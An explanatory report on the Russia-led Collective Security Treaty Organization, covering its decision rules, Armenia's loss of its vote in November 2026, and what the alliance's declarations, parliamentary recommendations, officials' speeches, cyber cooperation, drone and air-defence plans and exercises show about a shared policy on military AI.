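# The Collective Security Treaty Organization and military AI among Russia's allies

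## What the CSTO is and how it makes decisions

The Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO, or ОДКБ in Russian) is a military alliance of six former Soviet republics: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Armenia. Russia leads it, and its permanent staff work in Moscow. The members promise to defend one another, hold joint exercises and coordinate their positions on international security. In recent years, its leaders and parliamentarians have also begun to speak about artificial intelligence. Whether the six have a common policy on AI in their armed forces depends partly on how the alliance makes decisions and whom they bind.

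### The treaty and the charter

The alliance grew out of the Collective Security Treaty, which Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan signed in Tashkent on 15 May 1992. Azerbaijan, Belarus and Georgia joined in 1993. When the treaty's first five-year term ended in 1999, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Uzbekistan did not renew, as Troitskiy, Yun and colleagues (2023) recount in *Prospects for the development of the CSTO in new conditions*, a working paper from Tomsk State University in Russia. In October 2002, the remaining six signed a charter that turned the treaty into an organization with standing bodies. The charter took effect in September 2003, and the members amended both the treaty and the charter in December 2010.

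Under Article 4, the mutual-defence clause of the CSTO's *Collective Security Treaty, dated May 15, 1992* (2012), an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. If the attacked member requests help, the others must provide it, with military means if necessary. Article 6 leaves the decision to use force to the heads of state. The older version of Article 4 covered aggression by "any state or group of states". The 2010 amendments dropped that phrase, and according to a background note by the CSTO, the duty to help now extends to attacks by illegal armed groups.

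The alliance first deployed troops in January 2022, when violent unrest broke out in Kazakhstan and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for help. A CSTO force guarded key sites for about two weeks before going home. The CSTO has no army of its own, so the soldiers came from the Collective Forces, national units that members assign to the alliance for joint training and deployment.

### Who decides what

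The charter divides the work among several bodies, whose names are easy to confuse.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does | Force of its texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Security Council | Heads of the member states | Settles questions of principle; decides on the use of force | Decisions bind members |
| Council of Ministers of Foreign Affairs | Foreign ministers | Coordinates foreign policy | Decisions bind if they carry out a decision of the Collective Security Council |
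| Council of Ministers of Defence | Defence ministers | Coordinates military policy and arms cooperation | As for the foreign ministers |
| Committee of Secretaries of Security Councils | The secretaries of the members' national security councils | Coordinates national security, including information security | As for the foreign ministers |
| Permanent Council | Members' representatives to the alliance | Runs cooperation between summits | No binding force under the charter |
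| Secretariat | Civilian officials under the Secretary General | Organizes meetings, analyses, drafts documents | No binding force |
| Joint Staff | Military officers and contract employees | Proposes and coordinates military cooperation | No binding force |
| Parliamentary Assembly | Delegations from national parliaments | Adopts model laws, recommendations and statements | Recommends only |

Each member has one vote. Article 12 of the charter, which Troitskiy and colleagues reprint in full, requires consensus in the Collective Security Council, the two ministerial councils and the committee of secretaries on everything except procedure. Any member with a vote can therefore block a text, and Russia cannot outvote Kazakhstan or Tajikistan. However, the Collective Security Council may make a decision in a "limited format", which includes only the members that want to act, as long as no member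 objects. A state that stays out is not liable for the consequences. In principle, Russia and Belarus could use this format for a joint military AI project while the Central Asian members stood aside.

The treaty, further treaties under it and the decisions of the Collective Security Council are binding, but each state carries out those decisions under its own national law. The charter does not provide for a court, and disputes over its meaning go to consultations and then to the Council. A member that ignores its obligations can be suspended and eventually expelled.

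The charter does not oblige members to carry out declarations or statements, although these often come out of the same meetings as binding decisions. At the Bishkek summit of November 2025, the leaders signed both a general declaration and a decision on a new Collective Security Strategy, according to Kabar's *Number of documents signed at CSTO Collective Security Council in Bishkek* (2025). Only the decision is a type of text that the charter makes binding, and the strategy may still be worded so loosely that it requires little.

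A foreign ministers' meeting in Kazan in June 2026 shows the same split between formal decisions and statements. According to the CSTO Parliamentary Assembly, the ministers approved three draft decisions for the leaders to adopt: a counterterrorism strategy to 2030, new rules on classified information, and a commemorative medal. They also adopted four statements, including one on the use of information technology for sabotage and terrorism.

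The Parliamentary Assembly's texts have even less force. The CSTO Parliamentary Assembly (2024) describes its task as bringing national laws closer together through model acts and recommendations. A model act is a template that a national parliament can copy, rewrite or ignore. Troitskiy and colleagues count more than 80 such acts and recommendations between 2006 and 2022. They credit the Assembly with some harmonization of laws on terrorism and extremism, but find that it did nothing to help the alliance respond quickly in a crisis. They also find that the alliance's crisis bodies, the Military Committee of 2012 and the Crisis Response Center of 2018, perform mostly technical functions because any use of troops needs the consent of the heads of state.

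Article 9 of the charter, which matters particularly for diplomacy on AI, requires members to coordinate their foreign policy positions on international and regional security. Troitskiy and colleagues compiled a table of eighteen UN General Assembly votes on Ukrainian issues between 2014 and April 2023. All six members voted the same way in only two, both on human rights in Crimea, in 2017 and 2018. On the resolution of 2 March 2022 that condemned Russia's invasion, Belarus voted with Russia and the other four abstained. Ukraine is a harder test of coordination than AI, since an ally may have strong reasons of its own to keep its distance from the war. Still, the votes show that the duty to coordinate does not guarantee that CSTO members will vote with Russia at the UN.

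The Secretary General manages the Secretariat and speaks for the alliance but has no vote. Until 2015 a Russian held the post by informal agreement, and the members then switched to rotation in alphabetical order. Taalatbek Masadykov of Kyrgyzstan has held it since 1 January 2026, for a three-year term, as Usmanova (2025) reported in *CSTO leaders adopt declaration to strengthen collective security*. The chairmanship of the Collective Security Council changes each year. Russia holds it in 2026, and Tajikistan takes over on 1 January 2027, according to BelTA's *CSTO leaders adopt final Collective Security Council Declaration at Moscow summit* (2026). A Russian officer, Colonel General Andrei Serdyukov, heads the Joint Staff.

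### Armenia's freeze and the loss of its vote

Armenia is still a member but has had no vote since November 2026. Its dispute with the alliance goes back to Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region of Azerbaijan with an ethnic Armenian population. Azerbaijan took control of the region by force in September 2023, and the Armenian inhabitants fled. Armenia accused the alliance of failing to intervene (The Moscow Times, *CSTO Strips Armenia of Voting Rights*, 2026). Article 4 protects member states, but the region lay inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognized borders, so it was at least doubtful whether the article applied. Armenia nevertheless froze its participation in 2024.

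The charter has no procedure for a member to freeze its own membership. In practice, Armenia stopped paying its dues in 2024. Masadykov told reporters that it also sent no staff to the Secretariat or the Joint Staff, according to Radio Azattyk's *Армению лишили права голоса в ОДКБ* ("Armenia stripped of its vote in the CSTO"). Only the other five heads of state signed the Bishkek documents of November 2025. Armenian representatives still attended the weekly meetings of permanent representatives. Masadykov described this as "presence, but non-participation" in a 4 November 2026 report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *ОДКБ может рассмотреть лишение Армении права голоса, заявил генсек*. In the same report, he disclosed that Russia had drafted the decision against Armenia.

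The Collective Security Council adopted it in Moscow a week later, on 11 November 2026, with Vladimir Putin in the chair. The decision applies Article 25 of the charter, which deals with money. If a member leaves its debt to the common budget unpaid for two years, the Council is to take away its vote and suspend its right to nominate citizens for the posts that the alliance shares out by quota. Both penalties last until the member has paid in full. (The English text of the charter has "retention" of the right to nominate, which is a mistranslation; the Russian word means suspension.)

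Masadykov had tied the draft to non-participation as well as unpaid dues. If a member fails to meet obligations other than dues, Article 20 of the charter allows the Council to suspend it from the alliance's bodies and later expel it, but the Council chose the lighter measure.

Armenia lost its vote and its right to nominate officials. It kept its right to collective security, according to *Armenia loses voting rights in Russia-led security alliance over unpaid membership dues* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Days earlier, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had said that the basic guarantees would stay in place. Formally, the other five members must still help Armenia if it is attacked and asks for help.

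Armenia has not given the six months' notice of withdrawal that the charter requires, and the CSTO has not expelled it. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said in December 2024 that "in effect, we already consider ourselves outside the CSTO." He has also told the Armenian parliament that withdrawal would be welcome, and in June 2026 he ruled out paying the debt. By August 2026 he would "be glad" if the alliance expelled Armenia, because this would settle whether to leave, according to Meduza's *Russia-led military alliance strips Armenia of voting rights* (2026).

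Masadykov said at the Moscow summit that expelling Armenia was not on the agenda. PAN.am's *CSTO leaves decision on Armenia’s participation to Yerevan* reports that later that month the Secretary General called Armenia's status abnormal, left the choice to Armenia and repeated that it could resume participating once it had paid.

CSTO documents since 2024 are poor evidence of Armenia's views, and since November 2026 the alliance has been able to reach consensus without it. Evidence of Armenia's position has to come from its own statements and its votes at the United Nations, which the CSTO's decision does not affect.

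### Terms and evidence

Military AI means AI that armed forces use, for anything from sorting intelligence and advising commanders to recognizing targets and guiding weapons. Most of it does not fire weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons are a narrower class that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. A drone that searches an area and picks a vehicle to strike belongs to this class, but one that a pilot steers by video link to a chosen vehicle does not. Governments disagree about many systems between these two, and there is no agreed legal definition.

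Information security is the term most likely to mislead a Western reader. Article 8 of the charter lists it as a field of cooperation but does not define it. In CSTO usage, it covers both the protection of computer networks, which English speakers would call cybersecurity, and the protection of the public from content that governments consider harmful. The alliance's specialist body, the Working Group on Information Policy and Information Security, handles both. A CSTO official who warns about AI and information security may therefore mean faked videos or opposition websites, not weapons.

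The evidence on whether CSTO members share a policy on military AI includes the alliance's documents and its officials' speeches. These show what the governments were willing to endorse, and the type of document shows how firmly they endorsed it. A declaration on AI signed by all members would prove that they agreed on its wording, but not that any army had changed what it buys or how it fights.

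Cyber bodies, exercises, arms purchases and national programmes provide evidence of what the members do in practice. This evidence can show whether they build or use anything together, but it is the hardest kind to check because most reports of CSTO activity come from the members' state media or the alliance itself. Such reports are good evidence of what officials said but weak evidence of what works. BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, reported from the Moscow summit that the members intend to keep up the intensity of joint training for the Collective Forces, without indicating how well the training goes. Red Star (2026), the newspaper of Russia's defence ministry, counted 64 treaties and about 2,000 signed documents in the alliance's legal base, but this count does not show how many have been put into practice. When these sources report that a system with AI took part in an exercise,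 it is reasonable to believe that officials described it that way, and to wait for other evidence before concluding that the system worked.

At the United Nations, each government votes and speaks in its own name, and the UN keeps the record. These votes and speeches can reveal splits that a joint declaration hides. But each vote is on one particular text, and states vote for many reasons, including loyalty to whoever drafted it. Two allies that vote alike on autonomous weapons may still want different rules, so their explanations for their votes matter as much as the count.

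## What the alliance's documents and leaders say about AI

### Heads of state and foreign ministers

Only the heads of state could commit the whole alliance to a policy on military AI, and news reports from their last two summits mention no such commitment. Kabar lists fifteen documents from the Bishkek summit of November 2025, none with AI in its title. AI could plausibly appear in two of them, the new Collective Security Strategy and a plan for military cooperation from 2026 to 2030. Including AI in the strategy's list of threats would be weak evidence of a common policy, while a task in the cooperation plan, such as a joint purchase or a shared technical standard, would be much stronger evidence.

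The leaders' declaration from Bishkek was quite specific about nuclear arms. Russia had offered to keep to the limits of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, for at least a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. The leaders welcomed the offer and called on Washington to support it, according to *Leaders of post-Soviet security bloc urge US to back Russia's New START* (2025), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. So the allies can support a particular Russian position on arms control when they want to. A similar passage on autonomous weapons would be strong evidence of a shared policy, but press reports of the declaration quote none.

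A year later in Moscow, the leaders signed another declaration. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Лидеры стран ОДКБ приняли декларацию по итогам саммита* ("CSTO leaders adopt declaration after summit", 2026), they expressed concern about other coalitions' weapons near their borders, reaffirmed the ban on chemical and biological weapons, and called for keeping weapons out of space. The summary is short and does not mention AI, so the declaration may still refer to it, but AI was probably not one of its main subjects. The newspaper Izvestia listed the main themes of Vladimir Putin's summit speech in *Путин выступил на заседании Совета коллективной безопасности ОДКБ* ("Putin speaks at the CSTO Collective Security Council", 2026) as military cooperation, modernizing the Collective Forces, terrorism and other cross-border threats, and biological security. AI was not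 among them.

The foreign ministers came somewhat closer to the subject in Kazan in June 2026, when they issued a statement on the use of information technology for sabotage and terrorism. Judging by its title, the statement concerns hostile groups' use of digital tools, so it places no limit on members' own armies. At the same meeting, Kazakhstan's foreign minister spoke about AI as part of information security and cybersecurity, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's Foreign Minister Participates in CSTO Council of Foreign Ministers Meeting*. The examples were civil: a new Digital Code, an AI centre, a supercomputing cluster and a "smart city" project in the capital.

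### The parliamentarians' statement of June 2024

Members of parliament have written much more about AI than the leaders have, but they can only make recommendations. On 3 June 2024, the Council of the CSTO Parliamentary Assembly adopted an eight-point statement on AI, which the CSTO (2024) published in English.

The parliamentarians class AI as an information and communication technology, so they see its dangers much as the alliance sees those of the internet. They describe dangers ranging from "destructive influence on mass consciousness" to interference with critical infrastructure and security systems, but do not mention weapons.

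Their second point is that AI "in the civilian sphere" should be regulated, controlled, safe and reliable. The third is that states should negotiate international regulation under the United Nations, again only for civil AI. The fifth is a call for international cooperation without discrimination, also limited to civil AI. Since three of the eight points have this restriction, it is probably deliberate.

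The fourth point, which is not limited to civil AI, rejects "artificial restrictions on access" to AI technologies and to the infrastructure needed to develop them. It names no country, but Western export controls on advanced chips are the obvious target, since Russia and Belarus are both under sanctions. Overall, the parliamentarians want international rules on civil AI and free access to AI in general. The same chips can train a medical model or a targeting model, so this access matters to armies even though the statement never mentions them.

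Governments with opposite policies on military AI could accept this text. It sets no new limits on armies, so a government that opposes such limits could support it. A government that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons could also support it, on the grounds that separate talks in Geneva deal with those weapons. There was also a regional precedent for leaving the military out. In April 2023, the parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a looser grouping of former Soviet republics, adopted recommendations on AI that listed the exceptional status of the military sphere among their principles.

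The parliamentarians also welcome national AI strategies with "exclusively humane goals", and they count national security among those goals. They want members to use one another's AI achievements and develop their own software for large data sets. They promise to make the CSTO's territory a "comfortable jurisdiction" for AI developers and call for a "multipolar" technological world. They describe recommendations on national AI laws as timely.

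### The recommendations of December 2024

The full Assembly adopted those recommendations in Moscow on 9 December 2024. Its resolution sends them to the national parliaments for use in improving their laws. It contains no deadline or request to report back.

*Рекомендации для государств – членов ОДКБ* ("Recommendations for CSTO member states", 2024) covers AI and robotics "for the purposes of ensuring national security". It argues that a single policy on AI is especially important for a coordinated defence and security policy within the alliance, which is a much more direct case for a common approach than anything in the June statement. It begins with a survey of what each member already had.

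| Member | Main laws and plans on AI in the survey | Defence or security content |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | AI among the government's research priorities | A 2021 government programme plans AI systems for the armed forces |
| Belarus | A legal definition of AI; special rules for firms in a technology park | An information security concept that touches on AI |
| Kazakhstan | An AI development concept for 2024–2029; a draft Digital Code | Security among the priority areas for AI |
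| Kyrgyzstan | No specific rules in force; a draft Digital Code with a chapter on AI | None mentioned |
| Russia | A national AI strategy to 2030; laws on legal experiments with AI; 111 technical standards | National security among the strategy's aims |
| Tajikistan | Mentions of AI in a digital economy concept | Planned information security standards for AI systems |

The survey was meant to support a joint defence policy, but it found almost nothing about defence in the members' published legislation. Only the entry on Armenia refers to AI in the armed forces, and Armenia had already frozen its participation in the alliance. The other members may well have had military plans that they did not publish. The drafters write that only Russia has adopted strategic documents on AI, although their own survey includes the AI concept that Kazakhstan's government approved in July 2024.

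The members also lacked a common definition of AI. Russia's national strategy defines it as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual activity. The drafters consider this definition "poorly suited" to practice because imitation of human thought is too complex and vague a test for most of the people who would have to apply it. Their criticism also applies to Belarus's definition, which is almost the same.

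The drafters prefer the approach of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the European Union. The OECD defines an AI system by what it does, as a machine-based system that pursues goals set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment, with varying degrees of autonomy. This definition would be easier to apply to a weapon than one that requires proof that a system imitates human thought, because software that chooses a target and steers a drone towards it makes decisions that affect the physical world. However, the EU's AI Act, from which the drafters also borrow, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

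The document then sets out ten principles for regulating AI used for national security. Several are standard in AI policy elsewhere, namely legality, human rights, transparency and stricter treatment of riskier systems. Others are closer to the alliance's own concerns. States should supervise any system that could seriously harm individuals, society or the state, and should monitor security incidents continuously, because AI systems can have properties that nobody planned or documented. Members should exchange information about their work through fast channels, including confidential ones. Under the principle of technological sovereignty, they should prefer technology developed within the alliance. This would probably favour Russian suppliers, because Russia has by far the largest technology industry among the members.

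The principle of human control matters most for weapons. It requires that a person be able to intervene in an AI system's work and stop it, but doesn't require a person to approve each decision beforehand. A lethal autonomous weapon could therefore comply if an operator could call it off. Whether this is real control would depend on how much time the operator has and whether the communication link survives, and the text addresses neither question.

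The most concrete proposals concern a model strategy to bring national policies closer together. It would establish one set of rules for civil AI and another for military, dual-use and national security AI. Civil systems would face requirements in proportion to their risk. Anyone who wanted to build, introduce or operate a military, dual-use or "special-purpose" system would need a licence. Each member would set up an authority, or a system of authorities, to issue licences for military and special-purpose AI, keep a register of AI projects, organize safety assessments and exchange information with its counterparts.

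With a licence of this kind, a government would know who is building military AI on its territory. The licence would not by itself restrict what the system may do in combat, and each state would be licensing its own army's suppliers. The drafters also leave "dual-use" undefined. Image recognition, route planning and language models all have military uses, so under a strict reading much of the ordinary software industry would need a licence. That would be hard to reconcile with the drafters' own warning that excessive regulation could seriously slow AI development, and with the "comfortable jurisdiction" promised six months earlier.

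The strategy would also include a single code of AI ethics for the CSTO, which members could create partly by joining Russia's 2021 code. That code already had more than 380 signatories from 21 jurisdictions, including some from Belarus and Tajikistan. It is voluntary, so a shared version would add no legal duties. Although the drafters wanted Russia's ethics code, they rejected Russia's legal definition of AI, and they named Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan as the members leading in drafting AI legislation.

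### What the members have enacted since

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan have since turned their plans into law. Kazakhstan has adopted its Digital Code and a separate Law on Artificial Intelligence, which President Tokayev signed in November 2025. Kyrgyzstan enacted its own Digital Code in 2025. The draft in the Assembly's survey required each AI system to be assessed for the danger it posed, and added requirements for risk management, openness and human control for the more dangerous ones.

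Work on these laws began without the Assembly, whose drafters were partly describing a process already under way. Kyrgyzstan had published its draft code in August 2023 and Kazakhstan in April 2024, and Kazakhstan's AI concept of July 2024 already provided for new legislation on AI.

In April 2026, Armenia's parliament required broadcasters and audiovisual services to label content that AI has created or substantially altered, as the Eurasian Development Bank (2026) reports in *Искусственный интеллект в повестках стран — участниц ЕАБР* ("AI on the agendas of the bank's member countries"). The CSTO recommendations also call for compulsory labelling of AI-generated material, but the bank describes Armenia's legal approach as oriented towards EU standards. Armenia still has no comprehensive AI law. Across the region, the bank sees a gap between ambitious strategic plans and the maturity of institutions.

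It is unclear whether anyone has drafted the model strategy or whether any member has introduced the proposed licence for military AI. The Assembly has continued to produce model legislation on other subjects. According to the CIS Anti-Terrorism Center, parliamentarians from the five active members discussed harmonizing their laws at the Assembly's December 2025 session and adopted a model law and other documents that the center had helped to prepare.

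### The warnings of officials

Senior officials have been more direct about weapons than the parliamentarians. In November 2024, Imangali Tasmagambetov of Kazakhstan, then Secretary General, told a meeting of security council secretaries in Moscow that the military use of AI was growing rapidly. The threats he named included the mass production of lethal autonomous weapons and the lack of clear rules for their use, according to TASS's *CSTO Secretary General warns of risks of political destabilization via Internet*.

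A year later, Tasmagambetov (2025), in *Welcome address by the CSTO Secretary General Imangali Tasmagambetov*, repeated the warning almost word for word to the secretaries of the CIS states' security councils. The main change was that he added underwater targets to those the weapons could strike on land, in the air and on the surface. The rest of the speech covered the CSTO's security work: an operation against terrorist recruitment, drug seizures of more than six tons, special forces training and a programme to strengthen the Tajik-Afghan border. He described no measure on AI or autonomous weapons.

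At the Bishkek summit, Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, gave the heads of state a list of threats that required an immediate response from the alliance. It began with AI, drones and "lethal autonomous combat systems with self-learning algorithms", and also included cyberterrorism, the safety of power plants and closed borders, according to BelTA's *Lukashenko outlines challenges, threats requiring CSTO's prompt response* (2025). The list looks partly like a national agenda because border closures are a particular grievance of Belarus, though Lukashenko said that all the issues concerned every member.

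At the Moscow summit of November 2026, Lukashenko spoke of AI mainly as a tool of subversion. He said it was "cheaper to mobilize algorithms than mobilize armies", a phrase he attributed to Western opponents, and then turned to cyberattacks, armies of bots and fake news. BelTA's *Political will and speed* (2026) reports that he said the CSTO must not stay on the sidelines of such technology and put AI "in the same category", but added that the allies should not exaggerate it and first needed to understand it. Within the previous year, he had warned the same council about AI in connection with self-learning weapons.

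Masadykov, the current Secretary General, has also spoken of AI both as a tool for disinformation and as a weapon. As deputy secretary general, Masadykov accused Western countries of waging "hybrid wars" in which AI makes it easier to create and spread false messages. On 10 November 2026, the day before the Moscow summit, Masadykov told a security forum in Moscow that a new arms race had spread to military AI, including lethal autonomous systems, and that the "legal vacuum" around them risked widening conflicts, RIA Novosti reported. The general law of armed conflict applies to any weapon, so "vacuum" is too strong, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and Russia, the alliance's leading member, has opposed negotiating one.

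Masadykov raised the subject again before the Parliamentary Assembly on 2 December 2026. This time the Secretary General's concerns covered the use of AI in strategic decision-making to achieve military superiority, as well as weapons. Masadykov said the matter required "our closest attention", according to RIA Novosti. The agency reported no proposal for a rule, a programme or a joint position.

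The similar wording of these speeches suggests that the Secretariat has a standard list of threats that now regularly includes military AI. The members' governments may not have examined the list closely. At the Moscow summit, Belarusian President Lukashenko raised a similar doubt about the alliance's documents in general. Ministries had reviewed the roughly two dozen documents before the leaders, but he asked the other leaders to be frank: "do we really delve into every single issue there?"

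## What the alliance and its members do: cyber cooperation, drones and national programmes

### Information security

The alliance was working on computer networks and online content well before its officials began to warn about AI. All six members signed a treaty on information security in Minsk on 30 November 2017. It entered into force on 1 April 2019 for Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan (CSTO, 2019). Four ratifications were enough for it to take effect, and it binds any other signatory only after that state completes its own procedures. Armenia's Constitutional Court reviewed the treaty in 2019, as Armenian law requires before ratification.

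The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement on Cooperation of the Member States* (2019) reproduces the agreement in full. The agreement's most definite duty requires each state to prevent third parties from using its territory or networks to attack another member. Members must also help one another trace attacks, warn one another of threats and computer incidents, and supply information to investigators as far as national law allows. The first duty covers only third parties, so it does not bar members from intruding into one another's networks.

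Other provisions are looser. Members are to harmonize their laws and technical requirements, train specialists and support joint or compatible security systems. Each state pays for its own experts, members resolve disputes through consultations, and any member can leave with six months' notice. A government could do rather little and still claim to comply. In June 2024, five years after the agreement took effect, the foreign ministers of every member except Armenia stressed the importance of strengthening practical cooperation under it (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs of the States Members*, 2024).

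The agreement does not mention AI. Its provision on joint systems could cover an AI tool that detects intrusions into military networks, but the agreement sets no rules for such a tool. Like the alliance's other work on information security, the agreement also covers content. Its definition of "destructive information impact" includes weakening national security, creating social and political tension, and destroying "traditional spiritual and moral values".

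PROXY, a recurring operation that began in 2009, deals mainly with online content. Its name comes from a Russian phrase for countering crime in the information sphere. Police and security services in each country look for websites and accounts that they consider criminal, extremist or terrorist, try to have the material blocked, and may open criminal cases. The 2017 agreement supports this kind of work by requiring members to share their experience of identifying and blocking such websites and accounts.

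A count of blocked websites measures what the authorities did, so it can rise because there is more illegal material, because officials search harder or because they count more material as illegal. The same caution applies to a claim by Dmitry Gribkov, an assistant to the secretary of Russia's Security Council. In June 2025, he argued that joint work against computer crime showed that the "destructive impact" on CSTO members was intensifying (Interfax, *Destructive info impact on CSTO members intensifying*, 2025). Even a reliable count would not be evidence about military AI unless it recorded which tools the searchers used.

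The Consultative Coordination Centre for Computer Incident Response, which the heads of state created on 23 December 2014, is responsible for dealing with computer attacks. It connects the national bodies that handle incidents, and their contact offices supply it with analysis. According to the CSTO Parliamentary Assembly's *The CSTO Consultative Coordination Centre notes the growth of joint responses* (2022), the centre relies on the response centre for the Russian government's networks, which is part of the Federal Security Service (FSB). An ally that reports a weakness in its networks may therefore be reporting it to a Russian security service. This could make some members less candid, although the centre formally answers to the security council secretaries of all the members.

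The centre does meet and train. Armenia, which later froze its participation in the alliance, hosted the centre's council in June 2022, according to the National Security Service of Armenia's *XIII meeting of Council of CSTO Consultative Coordination Center* (2022). BelTA's *CSTO countries to stage cyber security technical drill in H2 2022* (2022) reports that the delegates there prepared a joint technical drill for later that year. In November 2022, they discussed the results of training for experts from the contact offices, which was probably that drill. The chairman reported growth in the "volume and quality" of joint responses, but the Assembly's account gives no numbers.

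By the council's twentieth meeting, in late 2025, the main concerns were attacks through suppliers, leaks of personal data, and delays in telling system owners about flaws in their software. AI could help both attackers and defenders with all of these, but 24.kg's *Representatives of CSTO countries discuss countering cyber threats* doesn't mention any discussion of AI.

In July 2026, the alliance proposed that cybersecurity become a key element of national defence and that members build ways to respond to digital threats and adopt common approaches to protecting critical infrastructure, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *ОДКБ предложила выработать единую защиту от киберугроз* ("CSTO proposes developing a common defence against cyber threats", 2026). Much of this was already in the 2017 agreement, and the CSTO Parliamentary Assembly had adopted a model law on information protection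 and cybersecurity in December 2023. A working system, such as shared monitoring or a joint response team, would be new, but the proposal does not show that one exists.

So far, this work has dealt with AI mainly as a source of false content. According to Izvestia, the Assembly's agenda for 2 December 2026 included an initiative on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. At the Bishkek summit of November 2025, Tajikistan's president, Emomali Rahmon, called for faster exchange of information and for new technologies, including AI, in counterterrorism, according to Fergana's *Putin Proposes Strengthening CSTO Military Capabilities with Russian Weapons and Equipment*. His proposal could cover anything from translation software to face recognition at border crossings.

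### New weapons and units for the Collective Forces

At the same summit, Vladimir Putin proposed a large programme to equip the Collective Forces with modern Russian weapons that had "proven their effectiveness in actual military operations", in the words of Kabar's *Putin proposes large-scale program to equip CSTO collective forces* (2025). This almost certainly referred to the war in Ukraine. The forces had grown 1.8 times to 30,000 personnel, according to Tasmagambetov, who was reviewing his three years as Secretary General in 24.kg's *Over 8 tons of drugs seized in 2025 during CSTO special operations*. Their equipment depends on what each member buys or Russia donates.

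A year later, in Moscow, Putin told the other leaders that work to equip the forces was continuing in a planned way, according to Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel. This suggests that the programme did not end with the speech, but evidence of delivery would be a contract, a list of weapons or a photograph of a unit with them. Modern Russian weapons could include some with AI, but weapons can be proven in combat without it, and artillery, armoured vehicles and piloted drones would all fit Putin's description.

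The Times of Central Asia interpreted the proposal as part of a Russian push for deeper military-technical integration, which seems right about Russia's aims. Shared equipment would tie the allies to Russian ammunition, spare parts and training, and with AI they would also depend on Russia for software updates and training data. It's less clear that the allies want this. In June 2026, Masadykov said that members' agencies had asked how Russia could share its experience of the war, RIA Novosti reported. That request doesn't show that they want shared equipment, because an army can learn from Russia's experience without buying Russian weapons.

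Serdyukov, the head of the Joint Staff, called the leaders' approval of the military cooperation plan for 2026–2030 the most important result of the year's work (Borisov, 2026, *В ОДКБ обозначили приоритеты на 2026 год*, "CSTO sets priorities for 2026"). He made carrying out the plan one of the Joint Staff's main tasks for 2026 (Interfax, 2025, *Объединенный штаб ОДКБ в 2026 году сосредоточит усилия на развитии военного сотрудничества*, "CSTO Joint Staff to focus on developing military cooperation in 2026"). A separate schedule for implementing the summit's decisions covers better command of the Collective Forces, stronger national contingents, joint training and peacekeeping. Officials' public descriptions of the schedule do not mention AI, though it could support any of these, particularly command.

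Drone units for the alliance's Collective Forces are still at the planning stage. On 16 March 2026, the alliance's Military Committee recommended that the general staffs "continue work" on including units for unmanned systems, electronic warfare and air defence in the contingents that members set aside for the alliance. BelTA reported the recommendation in April but overstated it in the headline, which announced that the Collective Forces would include such units. National armies may already have these units, but the recommendation does not show that any member has assigned one to the alliance.

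The alliance has gone further on air defence. At the Moscow summit in November 2026, the Collective Security Council adopted decisions on forming mobile air defence units to protect the Collective Forces during joint operations and on developing the alliance's aviation forces. Secretary General Masadykov described both decisions when the Russian news site Lenta.ru asked whether the alliance could protect Russian data centres if Russia moved them abroad (*В ОДКБ ответили на вопрос о возможной защите российских дата-центров*, "CSTO answers question about possible protection of Russian data centres", 2026). He said that members exchanged experience in protecting critical infrastructure, but did not promise to guard data centres.

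Electronic warfare matters more for autonomy. Most small military drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, on satellite navigation or on both. A jammer can block these signals, and the drone may then crash, drift or return home. Armies can respond by guiding the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, or by installing software that recognizes a target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it after the signal is lost. With such software, AI takes over part of the pilot's job. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to buy drones with more autonomy, and it works less well against drones that already have this software.

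On 2 December 2026, the Parliamentary Assembly considered recommendations on how one member's troops may use electronic warfare on another's territory, where jamming can also disrupt the host's radios, mobile phones and civil aviation. Lenta.ru quotes Anatoly Vyborny, a member of Russia's parliament, as saying that the Assembly adopted them (*В ОДКБ анонсировали создание общего рубежа обороны*, "CSTO announces creation of a common line of defence", 2026). Vyborny also said that the allies were harmonizing their rules and frequencies to avoid jamming one another, and would build a single, many-layered "dome" of electronic protection for the Collective Forces.

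The recommendations exist, but the dome is a plan that one parliamentarian described. It would need compatible equipment, a shared picture of who is using which frequencies, and someone with the authority to switch a jammer on or off. AI software could plausibly help to identify signals and assign frequencies quickly, though Vyborny did not mention this use in the remarks that Lenta.ru quotes. Governments or their general staffs would still have to adopt the rules.

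### What the exercises show

The alliance's members train together, but its event totals overstate how much. It held 61 joint training events in 2025 and planned 60 for 2026. According to Borisov, the 2025 total includes consultations, staff talks and working meetings to prepare exercises. Only eight of the events planned for 2026 were command-post or special exercises.

Three exercises ended in Belarus on 6 September 2025, Interfax reported: Interaction-2025 for the alliance's rapid reaction force, Search-2025 for reconnaissance and Echelon-2025 for supply. In October, peacekeeping troops at a training ground in Tajikistan practised keeping a ceasefire between two warring sides, according to Sputnik Kazakhstan.

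In his summary of the year, Serdyukov described drones as a threat. Troops practised setting up command systems and protecting command posts from enemy drones, Orlonskaya reports in *The heads of state of the CSTO approved the military strategy*. The summary names no drone model and does not mention AI. Soldiers can practise this defence with camouflage, jammers, nets and machine guns against a drone flown by a pilot. The exercises are therefore evidence that the alliance has adapted its training to drone warfare, but not that it has used AI. Serdyukov, the officer responsible for the exercises, also said that they had met all their training and research goals.

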